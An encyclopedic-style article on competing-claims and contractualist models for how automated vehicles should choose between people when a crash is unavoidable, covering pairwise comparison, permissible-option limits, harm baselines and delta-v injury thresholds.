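# Competing-claims models for machine decisions when harm is unavoidable

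## What it means to decide by competing claims

A competing-claims model is a method for choosing when every option leaves somebody worse off. The person applying it treats what each affected individual stands to lose as that individual's claim on the decision, then compares the claims with one another instead of adding up the losses. Moral philosophers developed the method for questions of distribution, such as which patients a health service should treat. Engineers and philosophers have since applied it to automated machines, mainly vehicles.

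*Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Evans, de Moura and colleagues, 2020) works through a typical case. An automated car carrying one young person and two adults is travelling down a city street at 15 metres per second (54 kilometres an hour) when a collision becomes unavoidable. The car can swerve left into an oncoming car carrying a young person and an old one, go straight on and hit a young pedestrian, or swerve right into a wall. At that speed, each crash would put someone at risk of severe injury.

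Each of these six people has a claim, which is a reason for the decision-maker to choose the option better for that person, based on what that one person stands to lose or gain. The pedestrian's claim counts against going straight on, and the passengers' claims count against hitting the wall. A claim in this sense is not a legal entitlement. Evans and colleagues treat it as a pro tanto reason, meaning that it counts in favour of an action but a stronger reason can defeat it.

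In *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, a paper on health budgets, Voorhoeve (2015) makes the strength of a person's claim depend on how much they would gain from help and how low a level that gain would start from. Thomas Nagel illustrates the second element in *The Justification of Equality*, his 1977 Tanner Lecture, with a parent of two children, one healthy and happy, the other with a painful handicap. The family can move to an expensive city, where the handicapped child would get special treatment, or to a pleasant suburb, where the healthy child would flourish. Nagel stipulates that the healthy child would gain substantially more from the suburb than the handicapped child would from the city. He still thinks it more urgent to help the handicapped child, although other considerations might outweigh that urgency. On the road, the second element usually matters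 less because most people are unhurt before the crash, so the strength of a claim depends mostly on how serious the threatened injury is. A pedestrian who would be injured more seriously than the passenger has the stronger claim.

On Voorhoeve's definition, claims compete if and only if nobody can satisfy them all. Most driving involves no such competition. Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2023) point out in *Automated Driving Without Ethics* that an automated car can usually keep both its passengers and everyone else safe by leaving longer gaps or slowing down around cyclists. Competition begins when a collision is inevitable, or when a risky manoeuvre sets the passengers' safety against somebody else's.

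### Comparing people one at a time

Nagel proposes settling such conflicts by pairwise comparison, which sets one person's claim against another's and never adds claims together. The decision-maker judges how bad each option is from each person's position, then finds the person with the strongest complaint against each option. She chooses the option that is "least unacceptable to the person to whom it is most unacceptable", which means that any alternative would be worse for someone than this option is for anyone.

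An invented example shows how far this can depart from minimising total harm. Suppose injuries in the street case are scored from 0 to 100, everyone involved starts out equally well off, and the scores are as follows.

| Option | Harm to each person | Largest single harm | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on | 80 to the pedestrian | 80 | 80 |
| Right, into the wall | 30 to each of three passengers | 30 | 90 |
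| Left, into the oncoming car | 20 to each of five occupants of the two cars | 20 | 100 |

A designer who wants the smallest total loss sends the car into the pedestrian. A designer who follows Nagel sends it into the oncoming car, because nobody there loses more than 20, whereas three people lose 30 each if the car hits the wall and one person loses 80 if it goes straight on. The two methods rank the options in opposite orders. Putting two more people in the oncoming car, at 20 each, would raise that option's total to 140 but would not change Nagel's answer. He makes the same point with his example of the family, where adding a third child who is also healthy and happy does not make it less urgent to help the handicapped one.

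Nagel contrasts two ways of being impartial. A utilitarian, who wants the greatest sum of well-being, merges everyone's point of view into a single "conglomerate" one and asks what is best from there. Someone making pairwise comparisons keeps the points of view separate. Both count every person fully and equally. The utilitarian does count the pedestrian's 80 points, so a defender of claims objects to combining them with other people's points, not to ignoring them.

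T. M. Scanlon arrived at a similar structure by asking about principles rather than outcomes. In his theory, contractualism, an act is wrong if every principle permitting it could be reasonably rejected by someone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism*, a person burdened by a principle has an objection to it, but a reasonable person withdraws that objection if every alternative would put a greater burden on somebody else. In the street case, the occupants of the oncoming car may object to a principle that directs the automated car at them. On these figures their objection fails, because it is worth 20 and every other principle leaves someone with an objection worth at least 30.

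Scanlon's test differs from Nagel's in two ways that matter for machines. It applies to principles for general use, which are what a programmer writes, rather than to single choices. It also allows objections unrelated to the size of an injury. If one rule distributes a burden by race and another distributes the same burden at random, a person who loses under the racial rule can object to how it treats her, even though somebody loses just as much under the random rule. The test depends on whether someone could reasonably reject a principle, not on whether anyone actually objects.

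The philosopher Derek Parfit used a simple case to contrast pairwise comparison with summing. One person, Blue, faces 100 days of pain, and each of a group of others faces 10. A doctor can treat either Blue or all the others. Anyone minimising total pain would treat the others once there were eleven of them, since 110 days is more than 100. Pairwise comparison weighs Blue's 100 days against each other person's 10 separately, so it favours Blue however many others there are. Parfit thought most people would side with Blue, but he suspected that pairwise comparison gives the right answer for the wrong reason. To show this, he changed the case so that everyone, including Blue, faces 100 days, and the choice is between sparing Blue all of hers and sparing everybody 10. Pairwise comparison still favours Blue because she has by far the most to gain, although she is no worse off than the rest. Parfit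 called that conclusion clearly false. He thought people had sided with Blue in the original case because of how badly off she was, and that contractualists should give extra weight to that while allowing the others to combine their complaints.

### Which objections count

Two restrictions distinguish the method. Evans and colleagues take both from Scanlon, in Parfit's formulation, and apply them to vehicles. Under the impersonalist restriction, no one may reject a principle on the ground that its results are bad in themselves, apart from being bad for someone. Munoz-Dardé (2019) notes in *In Praise of Lumpen Humanity* that Scanlon's impersonal values include natural beauty and cultural goods. If the wall belonged to a medieval church, its loss might matter a great deal, but none of the six people could cite the loss of a fine building as a complaint about what happens to them. Evans and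 colleagues therefore give the wall a harm of zero and set aside the historical or sentimental value of any object the car might strike. Scanlon does not deny that such things have value, but he confines his theory to what people owe one another, which he accepts is only part of morality.

The other restriction is individualist. Each objection must concern what a principle would do to one person, and she must be able to raise it on her own behalf. One of three passengers heading for the wall may object that she will be badly hurt, but she may not strengthen her case by adding that the other two will be hurt as well, because those injuries are not hers. This rules out adding up harms across people, and it produces the method's most awkward result. When one person and five people face the same death, the objections on each side are equally strong. This deadlock led the philosopher John Taurek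 to conclude that a rescuer may save either the one or the five.

Scanlon's own example, which Bertram reproduces in *Philosophers and the World Cup* (2006), shows most clearly what these restrictions are meant to achieve. Jones is trapped in the transmitter room of a television station with equipment on his arm, his hand mashed, receiving extremely painful electric shocks. Rescuing him now would interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match for fifteen minutes, while waiting would leave him there until the match ends, up to an hour later. If the viewers' small pleasures can be added together, some number of viewers is large enough to justify leaving him there. If his complaint is compared with each viewer's separately, no number is large enough, because no single viewer has a complaint that comes near his. (Bertram, posting during the 2006 tournament, doubted that most people would share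 the philosophers' verdict.) The method is meant to ensure that nobody has to bear a serious loss merely because it gives many other people small gains. Steuwer, in *Aggregation, Balancing, and Respect for the Claims of Individuals*, connects this with respect for each person who has a claim, including those the decision-maker does not save.

There is some evidence that the conviction is common, at least among philosophers. Voorhoeve reports an online survey of 532 people, mostly philosophy students at the London School of Economics and subscribers to a philosophy mailing list. About 95 per cent said that no number of mild headaches could justify letting a young adult die. But when the smaller harm was paraplegia, 68 per cent thought that preventing some large enough number of cases should come before saving the one life. Voorhoeve warns that the sample is probably unrepresentative even of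 philosophers. Still, the second figure is a problem for anyone who wants to ban adding up claims altogether, and the founders of the approach saw the difficulty themselves. Nagel wrote in the same lecture that "no plausible theory can avoid the relevance of numbers completely". Scanlon later called his book's treatment of aggregation "the part that seemed to me least satisfactory" (quoted in Zhang (2024), *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation*). Later writers have looked for a middle way, such as the principle in Voorhoeve (2014), *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, of adding up only claims that are strong enough relative to the strongest claim against them. This principle still prevents many trivial gains from outweighing a grave harm, but it lets numbers count when the competing claims are closer in strength.

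### Who decides

This reasoning has to happen before the car is on the road. Nyholm (2018), in *The ethics of crashes with self-driving cars*, explains that programmers must fix the car's response in advance because heavy vehicles moving at speed cannot always stop in time, and human drivers often react too slowly to take over. Where different responses endanger different people, the programmers' choice is an ethical one, whether or not they think of it that way. Their situation differs from the trolley problem, the philosophers' puzzle about diverting a runaway tram from five people towards one. Unlike the person at the tram's switch, who knows exactly what will happen, programmers do not know which crashes their cars will meet, and they cannot set aside legal and moral responsibility as the puzzle does.

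Evans and colleagues describe a "division of cognitive labour" between designer and machine. In their Ethical Valence Theory, a decision procedure for vehicles, the software executes the principle that its designers chose rather than searching for the one that people would find hardest to reject. The designers' principle may or may not pass Scanlon's test. Their 2023 chapter illustrates the division with an imaginary coffee machine that serves young men but never old women. The machine has no notion of age or sex, but its customers can still see discrimination in what it does, and the remedy is for people to program limits into it.

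Designers also face limits. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving, for example, rejected any distinction between potential victims by age, gender or physical or mental constitution. Some writers would give part of the choice to the car's owner. Nyholm cites Jason Millar, who thinks a car should act as a proxy for its owner's ethical outlook, and Patrick Lin, who calls the idea terrible because some owners would choose on racist grounds. Thinking in terms of claims suggests another difficulty, because the owner would be deciding how much other people's claims count against her own. Nyholm suggests a compromise in which common limits bind everyone, but an owner may choose to be more altruistic than they require. This fits the competing-claims approach fairly well, since a person can give up her own claim to protection but not a pedestrian's.

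Whoever writes the rule has to make several choices in order, because each one depends on those before it. They first need a test for when claims compete, since there is nothing to weigh if braking would spare everyone, and they need to state which manoeuvres are permissible. They then need a way to measure the claims of a passenger behind an airbag and a child on foot on the same scale. Next, they have to decide whether the strongest claim wins or whether many weaker ones can together defeat it. The table above gave each crash a known result, which no sensor can provide, so they also have to decide how much a one-in-ten risk of death counts against a certain broken leg. These choices have to come before the question of whether some people's claims should carry extra weight because of who they are, or because they are riding in the car. Finally, they have to explain to the person the rule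 failed to protect, or to that person's family, why every other rule would have left somebody else with a stronger complaint.

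## Establishing that harm is unavoidable and which options are permitted

Before software can weigh anyone's claim, it must detect that ordinary driving can no longer keep everyone safe. Evans and colleagues base this test on three duties: the car must not endanger its passengers' lives, must not endanger the lives of other road users, and must follow traffic regulations. At each step of the journey, the software checks every available action against all three. If at least one action satisfies them all, the car plans its movements by the usual criteria of performance and efficiency. Otherwise, a separate procedure weighs the claims.

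The software treats vehicles as rectangles and pedestrians as squares, and it predicts a collision whenever an action would make two shapes overlap. For traffic law, it uses a short list of rules suited to the road. On a straight road with a solid double line and no crossings, the rules are to stay out of the opposite lane, keep off the pavement and obey the speed limit.

Because traffic law is one of the duties, the test also picks out situations in which nobody has to be hurt. Suppose a cyclist falls in front of the car, too close for braking to help, and the lane on the far side of the double line is empty. The car would hit the cyclist if it stayed in lane and break the law if it crossed the line, so every action breaches a duty. But crossing the line harms no one, so no claims compete. Evans and colleagues settle such cases with a priority rule that puts avoiding harm to people before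 the traffic code, provided that the car then returns to a safe state and does not cause another collision. Only the remaining cases are dilemma situations in the strict sense, where the software predicts that every available option will harm or seriously endanger someone.

### What the test overlooks

The check considers only the options open to the car at that moment, so a car that took a blind bend too fast meets the condition just as one that did everything right does. Anyone judging whether harm was really unavoidable therefore has to examine the car's earlier actions as well. Braking earlier can change the outcome. When Evans and colleagues reran their street case at half the speed, the collisions with the pedestrian and the wall both fell below their threshold for severe injury. They mention a partial remedy, a "safe frontier" around the car that discourages any action after which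 braking alone could not prevent an accident. Crossing the frontier does not count as a dilemma, since other actions are still available.

The software also plans only one step ahead because it assumes that the crash follows at once, so a manoeuvre that avoids one collision could lead to another a few seconds later. It assumes perfect knowledge of where everybody is, but a real car might misidentify a drifting bag as a child and calculate that it must hit somebody even though the road is clear.

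*Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity* (Rakow, Collenette and colleagues, 2025) provides terms for this kind of mistake. It uses a model from epistemic game theory, the branch of game theory that represents what each participant believes. The model records the true state of the traffic and each vehicle's beliefs about it. A vehicle is in conflict when, given its beliefs, no available strategy clearly serves its goals better than the rest. The conflict is merely believed if a solution that would satisfy everyone exists but the vehicle has not identified it. AIhub's *Designing value-aligned autonomous vehicles* (2025), a summary by the same researchers, gives an example where this can happen. A dog runs into the road, and the car can hit it, steer into a roadside barrier or swerve towards an oncoming automated car. If the other car would move over, swerving harms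 nobody, and the conflict exists only because the first car doesn't know what the other will do. The opposite mistake is arguably worse, because software that fails to detect a person may classify a fatal manoeuvre as safe and never weigh the competing claims.

Rakow and colleagues prefer to find conflicts before the car is on the road. Developers start with deliberately rough assumptions about what people value and model a typical encounter, such as a car overtaking a cyclist. They then look for situations where goals clash, using simulations or a reachability analysis, a systematic search through the states the system could get into. They discuss these situations with the people affected, revise the model and repeat. A car that overtakes at the legal distance can still intimidate cyclists, who may cite splashing, noise or obstruction as reasons. Once the cars are in use, developers can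 find further conflicts in logs and complaints.

Most conflicts found this way would not threaten anyone with serious injury, because Rakow and colleagues count any situation in which every option compromises some relevant value, such as punctuality or saving fuel. They would let the car hand some of these decisions to a passenger or a fleet operator, but that would help little just before a crash. The search through possible encounters is more useful for dilemma situations, because it might show that they occur repeatedly at a certain kind of junction, which would be a reason to approach such junctions more slowly.

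Rebecca Davnall, in *Science and Engineering Ethics*, doubts that the car would have much to weigh even in a real dilemma. She argues that, given how little the car will know, braking in a straight line is always less risky than swerving. Tyres have limited grip, and any grip used for turning is not available for stopping. This is a good reason to make straight-line braking the default, but it does not settle the matter for someone who thinks in terms of claims. The option with the least overall risk may still put most of that risk on the person directly ahead, who can ask for a justification.

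### Whether such cases matter for vehicles

Other critics think the whole topic is a distraction. Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, sets out four of their arguments and answers each. He uses "trolley case" to mean a case in which the car must take one of two actions, the outcome of each is known, and neither can satisfy the interests of everyone affected.

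The bluntest objection to using such cases is that they will not happen. Defenders usually reply with a plausible example, such as a bus that swerves into the car's lane on a two-lane bridge, so that the car must hit either the bus or the side of the bridge. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argues that a car going slowly enough to make a meaningful choice will probably not face a dilemma, and that a car going fast enough to face one will probably lack the control to choose. Keeling accepts this for the sake of argument but denies that it matters. Ideal gases, whose particles take up no space and collide with perfect elasticity, do not exist, yet the Ideal Gas Law describes real gases well in a broad range of conditions. An invented case can likewise isolate one feature of an action and show whether it makes a moral difference.

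In Keeling's own example, a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. If the car brakes, the motorcyclist will slide into the crowd and kill people. If it accelerates into him, he will die and the crowd will be safe. Anyone who thinks that only avoiding harm matters must say that the car is required to kill him. Keeling assumes that the car is permitted to brake, and concludes that it also matters whether a car does harm or merely allows it. He concedes that cases like this will not help engineers build cars that are better at avoiding crashes, and can only show that a proposed account of what matters in a crash is wrong or incomplete.

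According to the Moral Difference Argument, trolley cases are too unlike real collisions to teach us anything. In the simple version, critics say these cases omit things that matter on the road, such as who caused the danger or what a manufacturer owes its passengers. Keeling answers that a consideration does not stop mattering just because others matter too. The better version, from Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids, is that real crashes involve risk, and reasoning about risk is different in kind from reasoning about known outcomes. Keeling replies that calculating an expected value requires first knowing what is valuable, which trolley cases can help us work out. His reply works if risk affects only how much weight each outcome gets. But some contractualists think that the chance of harm a person faced beforehand determines what she can complain about, and for them risk changes the moral question.

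Keeling takes most seriously the argument that cars could not deliberate in the way trolley cases suggest. Rules drawn from these cases require software that follows explicit instructions, but engineers increasingly use neural networks, which contain no such rules. Keeling accepts this as a decisive objection to what he calls collision optimisation algorithms, which take a crash as input and return the permitted actions. He adds that these algorithms need information the car will not have, such as how many people are in danger. He defends a more modest use of the cases, which is to work out what makes an action right so that engineers and others can take account of it during design. This defence creates a problem for competing-claims models, because the decision procedure in the Ethical Valence Theory seems very similar to the kind of algorithm he gives up. A designer can still use claims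 to judge how a car behaves in tests, whether or not its software represents them.

Himmelreich also argues that philosophers are asking the wrong question, because people disagree about morality and society therefore needs a fair compromise between their values rather than a correct answer about crashes. Keeling agrees that the public must find the cars' behaviour broadly acceptable, but he says this might not be sufficient, since a majority could settle on an immoral rule. The public also accepts laws against theft and murder, which rest partly on moral arguments.

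### People the car may not bring into a crash

Even in a genuine dilemma, some options may be impermissible before any weighing starts. Hübner and White (2018), in *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars*, object to rules that simply minimise harm, including rules that people might agree to if they did not know what position they would occupy in a crash. They compare such rules with John Harris's survival lottery, a thought experiment in which a computer picks a healthy person at random to be killed so that her organs can save two or more patients. The lottery would reduce deaths, but Hübner and White expect readers to reject it. For the same reason, they think a car should not drive into a roadside café to save its passengers, because the customers are not involved in the crash and the car must not involve them. Among people already involved, Hübner and White would still minimise harm, though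 a designer could accept their distinction between involved and uninvolved people and compare the involved people's claims pairwise instead.

Hübner and White offer two ways of separating involved from uninvolved people, one of which relies on Philippa Foot's distinction between a negative right not to be harmed and a positive right to assistance. When the stakes are comparable, negative rights generally come first, however many people need help. A person is involved if the crash would affect her were the car to take no action, and uninvolved otherwise. The resulting rule forbids the car to swerve into any occupied lane, pavement or building. Foot might not have accepted this application, because she thought that the driver of a runaway tram has a negative duty towards everyone in its path, and an automated car seems similar to the driver. Hübner and White reply that the designer of the algorithm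 is arguably closer to a bystander at the switch. That is debatable, since the designer helped to put the car on the road, whereas the bystander did not start the tram.

Judith Jarvis Thomson's alternative appeals to differences in people's claims. She uses "claim" more broadly than Nagel or Voorhoeve do, to cover promises, warnings and consent as well as what someone stands to lose. In one of her examples, five railway workmen know that their track is dangerous and earn extra pay for working there, while a picnicker is on the other track because the mayor invited him and guaranteed his safety. If the mayor has to decide which way the tram goes, the picnicker has the stronger claim against him. By analogy, somebody in a café has not agreed to the hazards of traffic and can expect to be safe. This approach suggests keeping cars out of places where people have not accepted those hazards, but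 it gives no special protection to a driver in the next lane, who has accepted them. Hübner and White do not choose between the two approaches.

Lawlor (2021), in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, compares cases to reach a stricter rule, that a car may swerve to avoid someone in its path only if it can do so without putting others at risk. In his main example, six people run across a road in front of a car. The first reaches the far lane, five are still in the car's way, and a seventh has decided to wait on the pavement. Most people who would divert a tram from five people towards one would still not steer the car into the person on the pavement. Lawlor explains the difference by treating pavements, pedestrian crossings and traffic islands as safe spaces. He then extends this protection to everyone except those who are somewhere they should not be, so it also covers the runner who has reached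 the far lane and the passengers of a lawfully driven car.

Lawlor's safe spaces limit what a car may do, but they do not give it a goal. If another vehicle is heading for people on the pavement, the car need not block it if doing so would harm its own passenger. The rule also applies whether or not the people in the road are to blame. A car should stay off the pavement even when a gust of wind has blown two people into the road, partly because no software could reliably tell them from people who had stepped out carelessly.

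Lawlor's most contentious case involves risk. A truck appears in front of a car with five passengers. If the car stays on course, it has a 90 per cent chance of a collision in which each passenger has a 40 per cent chance of dying, so each faces a 36 per cent risk of death. If it swerves, a pedestrian on the pavement faces a 1 per cent risk. Lawlor says the car should not swerve, because only a negligible risk to the pedestrian could justify it and 1 per cent is far too high. This conflicts with pairwise comparison as well as with minimising harm, since each passenger's risk is 36 times the pedestrian's. He supports his answer with the case of a surgeon who could save five patients by operating on a healthy man without his consent, with a 1 per cent chance of killing him. However, the surgeon would be using the man to save the others, whereas the pedestrian's presence does not help the passengers.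 Many moral philosophers think this difference matters, so the comparison gives Lawlor less support than he needs.

His argument from predictability is stronger. If cars swerve to save the greater number, a careful pedestrian can die because of what strangers do in the road. If cars do not swerve, people have more control over their own safety and a reason to be cautious, which might make the roads safer overall. A contractualist can also use this argument, because it gives people a reason to object to a swerving rule regardless of how badly any of them would be hurt.

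### The duty of care

Engineers at Ford and Stanford reached a similar limit through American traffic law. *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* (D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues, 2022) starts from the duty of care, the legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm other road users. A car owes this duty to each of them separately, and it may not breach its duty to one to resolve a conflict with another. Within that limit, it may break the traffic code to avoid an imminent collision if no lawful manoeuvre would work and obeying the code would do more harm. Otherwise it must follow explicit rules. Where the law calls for judgement, it may choose manoeuvres that keep traffic moving as long as they create no unreasonable risk.

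The permission to break the code corresponds to the necessity defence, which excuses someone who broke a law to prevent a greater and imminent harm. In a California case about reckless driving on the way to a hospital, the judge wrote that no citizen need "bleed to death at the altar of the Vehicle Code". Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023), an interview with the engineer Chris Gerdes, a co-author of the paper, gives the standard example of a cyclist entering the car's lane. If nothing is coming the other way, the self-driving car should cross the double yellow line. If another car is coming, the self-driving car should stay in its lane and do everything physically possible to avoid the cyclist, "without dragging anybody else into it". Gerdes wants the car to resolve the conflict with the road user who created it.

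D'Amato and colleagues express the duty of care as distances. They draw a duty-of-care envelope around the car, marking the smallest acceptable gap between it and another road user. The size of the gap depends on speed, road surface and who the other road user is. Inside this envelope is a collision envelope, which is little more than the car's outline plus a margin for sensor error. The principles treat any collision as harm, regardless of severity, so the software only has to predict whether a collision will occur and avoids the difficult task of forecasting injuries. Read strictly, though, the principles would also forbid the car to scrape a neighbouring vehicle to avoid killing a child.

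They also maintain that driving law amounts to a social contract and adequately defines a car's ethical responsibilities. Scanlon's contractualism does not support such a strong claim, since a law may be in force even though someone could reasonably reject it. Lawlor more carefully appeals to particular legal responsibilities because he thinks they are good ones, and he rejects the view that designers can ignore ethics and just follow the law.

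### Three jaywalkers and one person on the pavement

Suppose a car is driving lawfully when three people step out too close for it to stop. It will kill all three if it brakes in its lane, or one person standing on the pavement if it swerves there. It has no other options.

A designer who minimises deaths would choose to swerve. Pairwise comparison gives no answer, because the person on the pavement and each jaywalker face the same loss. Each of the limits described above breaks this tie by requiring the car to brake as hard as it can and stay in its lane. Hübner and White count the person on the pavement as uninvolved, however they define involvement. For Lawlor she is in a safe space, and for D'Amato and colleagues the car may not breach its duty to her to save the three jaywalkers.

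The agreement ends if the one person is instead driving an oncoming car. Lawlor and the Stanford group would still forbid the swerve. Hübner and White's appeal to rights also implies that swerving is forbidden, since that driver would be unharmed if the car took no action. But their appeal to claims implies that the car should swerve to save three, because the oncoming driver has accepted the risks of traffic and so counts as involved, and harm among the involved should be minimised.

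If the person is back on the pavement but the swerve would only break her wrist, each jaywalker's claim is far stronger than hers, and pairwise comparison clearly favours swerving. Lawlor's rule and the duty of care still prohibit swerving. An appeal to negative rights is less rigid, because those rights take priority mainly when the stakes are comparable, and a broken wrist is not comparable to a death. This position seems more defensible, because predictability is not a strong enough reason to let three people die to spare one person a broken wrist.

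### When every option breaks a limit

Limits of this kind can rule out every option. A car whose brakes have failed on a hill might have a café straight ahead, a bus queue on the pavement to the left, and people on a pedestrian crossing to the right. All these people are in safe spaces, and the car owes each of them a duty of care. Gerdes's advice to resolve the conflict with the person who created it does not help, because a mechanical fault created it.

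Hübner and White's appeal to rights always permits taking no action, since by their definition this cannot harm anyone uninvolved. In this case the car would carry on into the café. But it is unclear what taking no action means for a machine that is constantly steering. A car that doesn't turn its wheels at a bend will leave the road. Lawlor avoids this problem by defining the car's path as the course of its lane. This definition is sensible, but it is a stipulation, and it gives no guidance if another vehicle has already knocked the car towards the pavement.

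Designers could instead rank the limits and break the least important. Lawlor offers some basis for this, saying that the norm against driving on the pavement is stronger than the one against driving on the wrong side of the road. The Stanford envelopes allow something similar, because a car could pass closer to someone than its duty of care normally permits without hitting her. D'Amato and colleagues themselves warn that an over-cautious envelope could prevent feasible evasive action when duties to several people conflict.

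In the hill case, neither approach helps much, because every course ends in a collision with people who have equal protection. The designer therefore has to compare their claims directly, starting with how badly each person would be hurt.

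## Measuring how strong each person's claim is

The strength of a claim usually depends on how much someone stands to lose and how badly off they would end up. The person who would lose more may not be the one who would end up worse off. Suppose a car must hit either a healthy pedestrian or a motorcyclist who is lying in the road with a broken pelvis after an earlier crash. On a scale of well-being from 0 to 100, the collision would take the pedestrian from 90 to 40 and the motorcyclist from 45 to 10. The pedestrian would lose more, 50 points against 35, but the motorcyclist would end up much worse off. A designer who measures only losses would send the car into the motorcyclist, while one who shares Nagel's concern for the worse off might protect him.

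The models for vehicles measure only each person's loss. This simplification matters little on the road, where almost everyone starts out unhurt and a car could hardly detect who is already ill. It would matter far more in a hospital, because patients differ so much in how ill they are before anyone decides whom to treat.

### Loss compared with what?

A loss is the difference between two states, so measuring it requires a baseline. When there are only two options, the gap between them is enough, but a third option leaves more than one possible baseline. In the invented scores for the street case, each passenger suffers a harm of 30 if the car hits the wall, 20 if it hits the oncoming car and 0 if it goes straight on. A passenger's complaint against hitting the wall is 30 if the baseline is being unhurt, but only 10 if the baseline is the crash with the oncoming car.

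Some baselines also favour particular manoeuvres. If the baseline is what happens if the car stays on course, a pedestrian straight ahead counts as losing nothing when the car hits her, because it would have hit her anyway. A designer may have good reasons for keeping the car on course, such as Hübner and White's appeal to rights, but should argue for them openly rather than build them into the measurement.

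*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) gives an example in which whether a car harmed its driver depends heavily on the baseline, meaning the outcome his injury is compared with. An automated car on a highway detects a stationary car that it will hit in eight seconds. It could alert its driver, Bob, but the system allows drivers ten seconds to react. The software steers into the safety fence instead, which injures Bob. Staying on course would have injured both drivers much more severely.

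Their answer uses a default utility, the level of well-being below which an outcome can count as harm. An action harms someone if it leaves her below the default and if choosing it over some alternative caused this outcome instead of a better one. They score Bob's possible outcomes as 1 for no injury, 0.5 for hitting the fence and 0 for hitting the stationary car. Their test of causation allows some facts to be held fixed. If we hold fixed that the car did not hit the stationary one, Bob would have been unhurt had it not hit the fence. So if the default is being uninjured, the car harmed him.

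Beckers and colleagues add a stricter notion of harm for cases like this one. An action strictly harms someone only if the alternative would not have left that person even worse off. Staying on course would have left Bob even worse off, so the manufacturer can admit that the car harmed him and still argue that it was justified. Bob replies that if the car had alerted him, he would have swerved around the obstacle and returned to his lane. If he is right, the car strictly harmed him. The definition doesn't settle the dispute, but it shows that the two sides disagree because of the list of actions the manufacturer gave the software.

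Choosing the default is a moral judgement. A customer who leaves no tip arguably harms the waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but merely fails to benefit him in European countries where nobody expects one. Beckers and colleagues regard it as an advantage that the default can vary in this way. On the road, the natural default is that each person leaves the scene unhurt. Passengers and pedestrians need the same default, because a lower one for either group would weaken its claims before anyone compared them.

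The measured harm also depends on which options are compared. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern's *Quantifying Harm* (2022) discusses a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60 per cent and does nothing for the rest, so 20 per cent die. Another cures 80 per cent and kills 20 per cent. Jonathan Richens and two colleagues compare each treatment with no treatment and conclude that the first harms nobody and the second harms 10 per cent of patients. When all three options are compared at once, the first harms 16 per cent and the second 20 per cent. The first treatment does less harm in both comparisons, which fits doctors' preference for it, but the gap shrinks from 10 percentage points to 4.

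*Quantifying Harm* measures harm as the shortfall of the actual outcome from the default or the alternative outcome, whichever is lower. This makes sense for judging what an action did to someone, but it is a poor measure of the strength of their claim beforehand. Driving Bob into the fence gives a harm of 0.5, the distance from the default of 1. Staying on course also gives 0.5, because the fence was the best alternative the software could have brought about. Yet Bob would prefer the fence. The plain shortfall from the default is a better basis for a claim because it ranks the two outcomes correctly, with 0.5 for the fence and 1 for the stationary car.

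### From speed to injury

Evans and colleagues use the size of the change in a person's velocity, written Δv, as the main sign of how serious a crash is. This measure has the kind of baseline described above, since a person whose velocity does not change suffers no harm. *Momentum-Based Access and Speed Control for Improved Safety in Heterogeneous Road Networks* (2025) supports their choice, calling Δv the best available measure for anyone without sophisticated crash-test equipment. Software can also estimate Δv before impact.

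Evans and colleagues assume that when two vehicles collide, momentum is conserved and both vehicles move at the same velocity afterwards. Suppose a 2,000-kilogram car and a 1,000-kilogram car collide head-on, each travelling at 10 metres per second. Both then move in the heavier car's direction at 3.3 metres per second. The heavier car's velocity has changed by 6.7 metres per second and the lighter car's by 13.3, so the people in the lighter car have the stronger claim. If a car hits a wall, the model assumes that the car stops. If it hits a pedestrian, who is much lighter, the model assumes that the car's speed doesn't change and that the pedestrian takes on that speed.

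They then need to know when a change in velocity becomes dangerous. Doctors grade injuries on the Abbreviated Injury Scale, and a severe crash is typically one that gives a person a 10 per cent chance of an injury graded 3 or higher. Evans and colleagues take the following thresholds from earlier studies.

| Type of collision | Δv threshold (m/s) | Equivalent (km/h) |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 6.94 | 25 |
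| Vehicle, frontal | 7.78 | 28 |
| Vehicle, rear | 10.56 | 38 |
| Vehicle, driver's side | 5.56 | 20 |
| Vehicle, passenger's side | 6.39 | 23 |

The pedestrian figure comes from a study that used a different test. That test adds the squares of the grades of the worst injuries in three regions of the body, and a total above 9 counts as severe. A single grade 3 injury scores exactly 9, so it doesn't qualify. The pedestrian and vehicle thresholds therefore mark slightly different degrees of injury, although they look comparable.

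Harm is the change of velocity multiplied by a vulnerability constant:

harm = c × Δv, where c = 1 / (1 − probability of severe injury)

The constant is 1 when the probability is zero, 1.11 when it is 10 per cent, and 2 when it is 50 per cent. In the street case, the car hits the pedestrian at 14.1 metres per second. With a constant of 1.11, her harm is 14.1 × 1.11, or 15.7, which is the published figure.

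That figure is surprisingly low, since a constant of 1.11 implies that a pedestrian struck at 51 kilometres an hour has only a 10 per cent chance of severe injury. The published harm to the passengers if the car hits the wall, at almost the same speed, is 15.8, so their claim is slightly stronger than hers. At half the original speed, her harm equals her change of velocity, so the constant is 1. The worked example appears to use a probability of 10 per cent above the threshold and zero below it, rather than the actual probability at each speed, as the formula requires.

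Crash records suggest a very different comparison. Pickering and Burnham (2022), in *Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Collision Injury Severity Levels for Ethical Decision Making*, cite a British study of 108 collisions with pedestrians. At 50 to 60 kilometres an hour, 89 per cent of the injuries were severe and 11 per cent fatal, on the British government's categories, and none were slight. They also describe a crash test in which a Toyota Yaris hit a rigid barrier at 15.6 metres per second. Its front crumpled by 0.56 metres, just within the 0.59 metres its design allows before the passenger compartment begins to give way. If the pedestrian's probability of severe injury were 90 per cent, her constant would be 10 and her harm 141, about nine times the published figure. An error here is serious for a method that compares people one at a time, because it can change whose claim is strongest.

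Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the constant is imperfect and list many other sources of error:

- The car does not know how people are sitting or how strong the other vehicle is.
- The data for vehicles cover belted people aged 16 to 55 in front seats. One of the people in the street case is over 65.
- A pedestrian's age affects her injuries, but the curve reflects the average for the population studied.
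- The records come from a few countries and leave out many minor crashes, and investigators often have to estimate the speed of impact.
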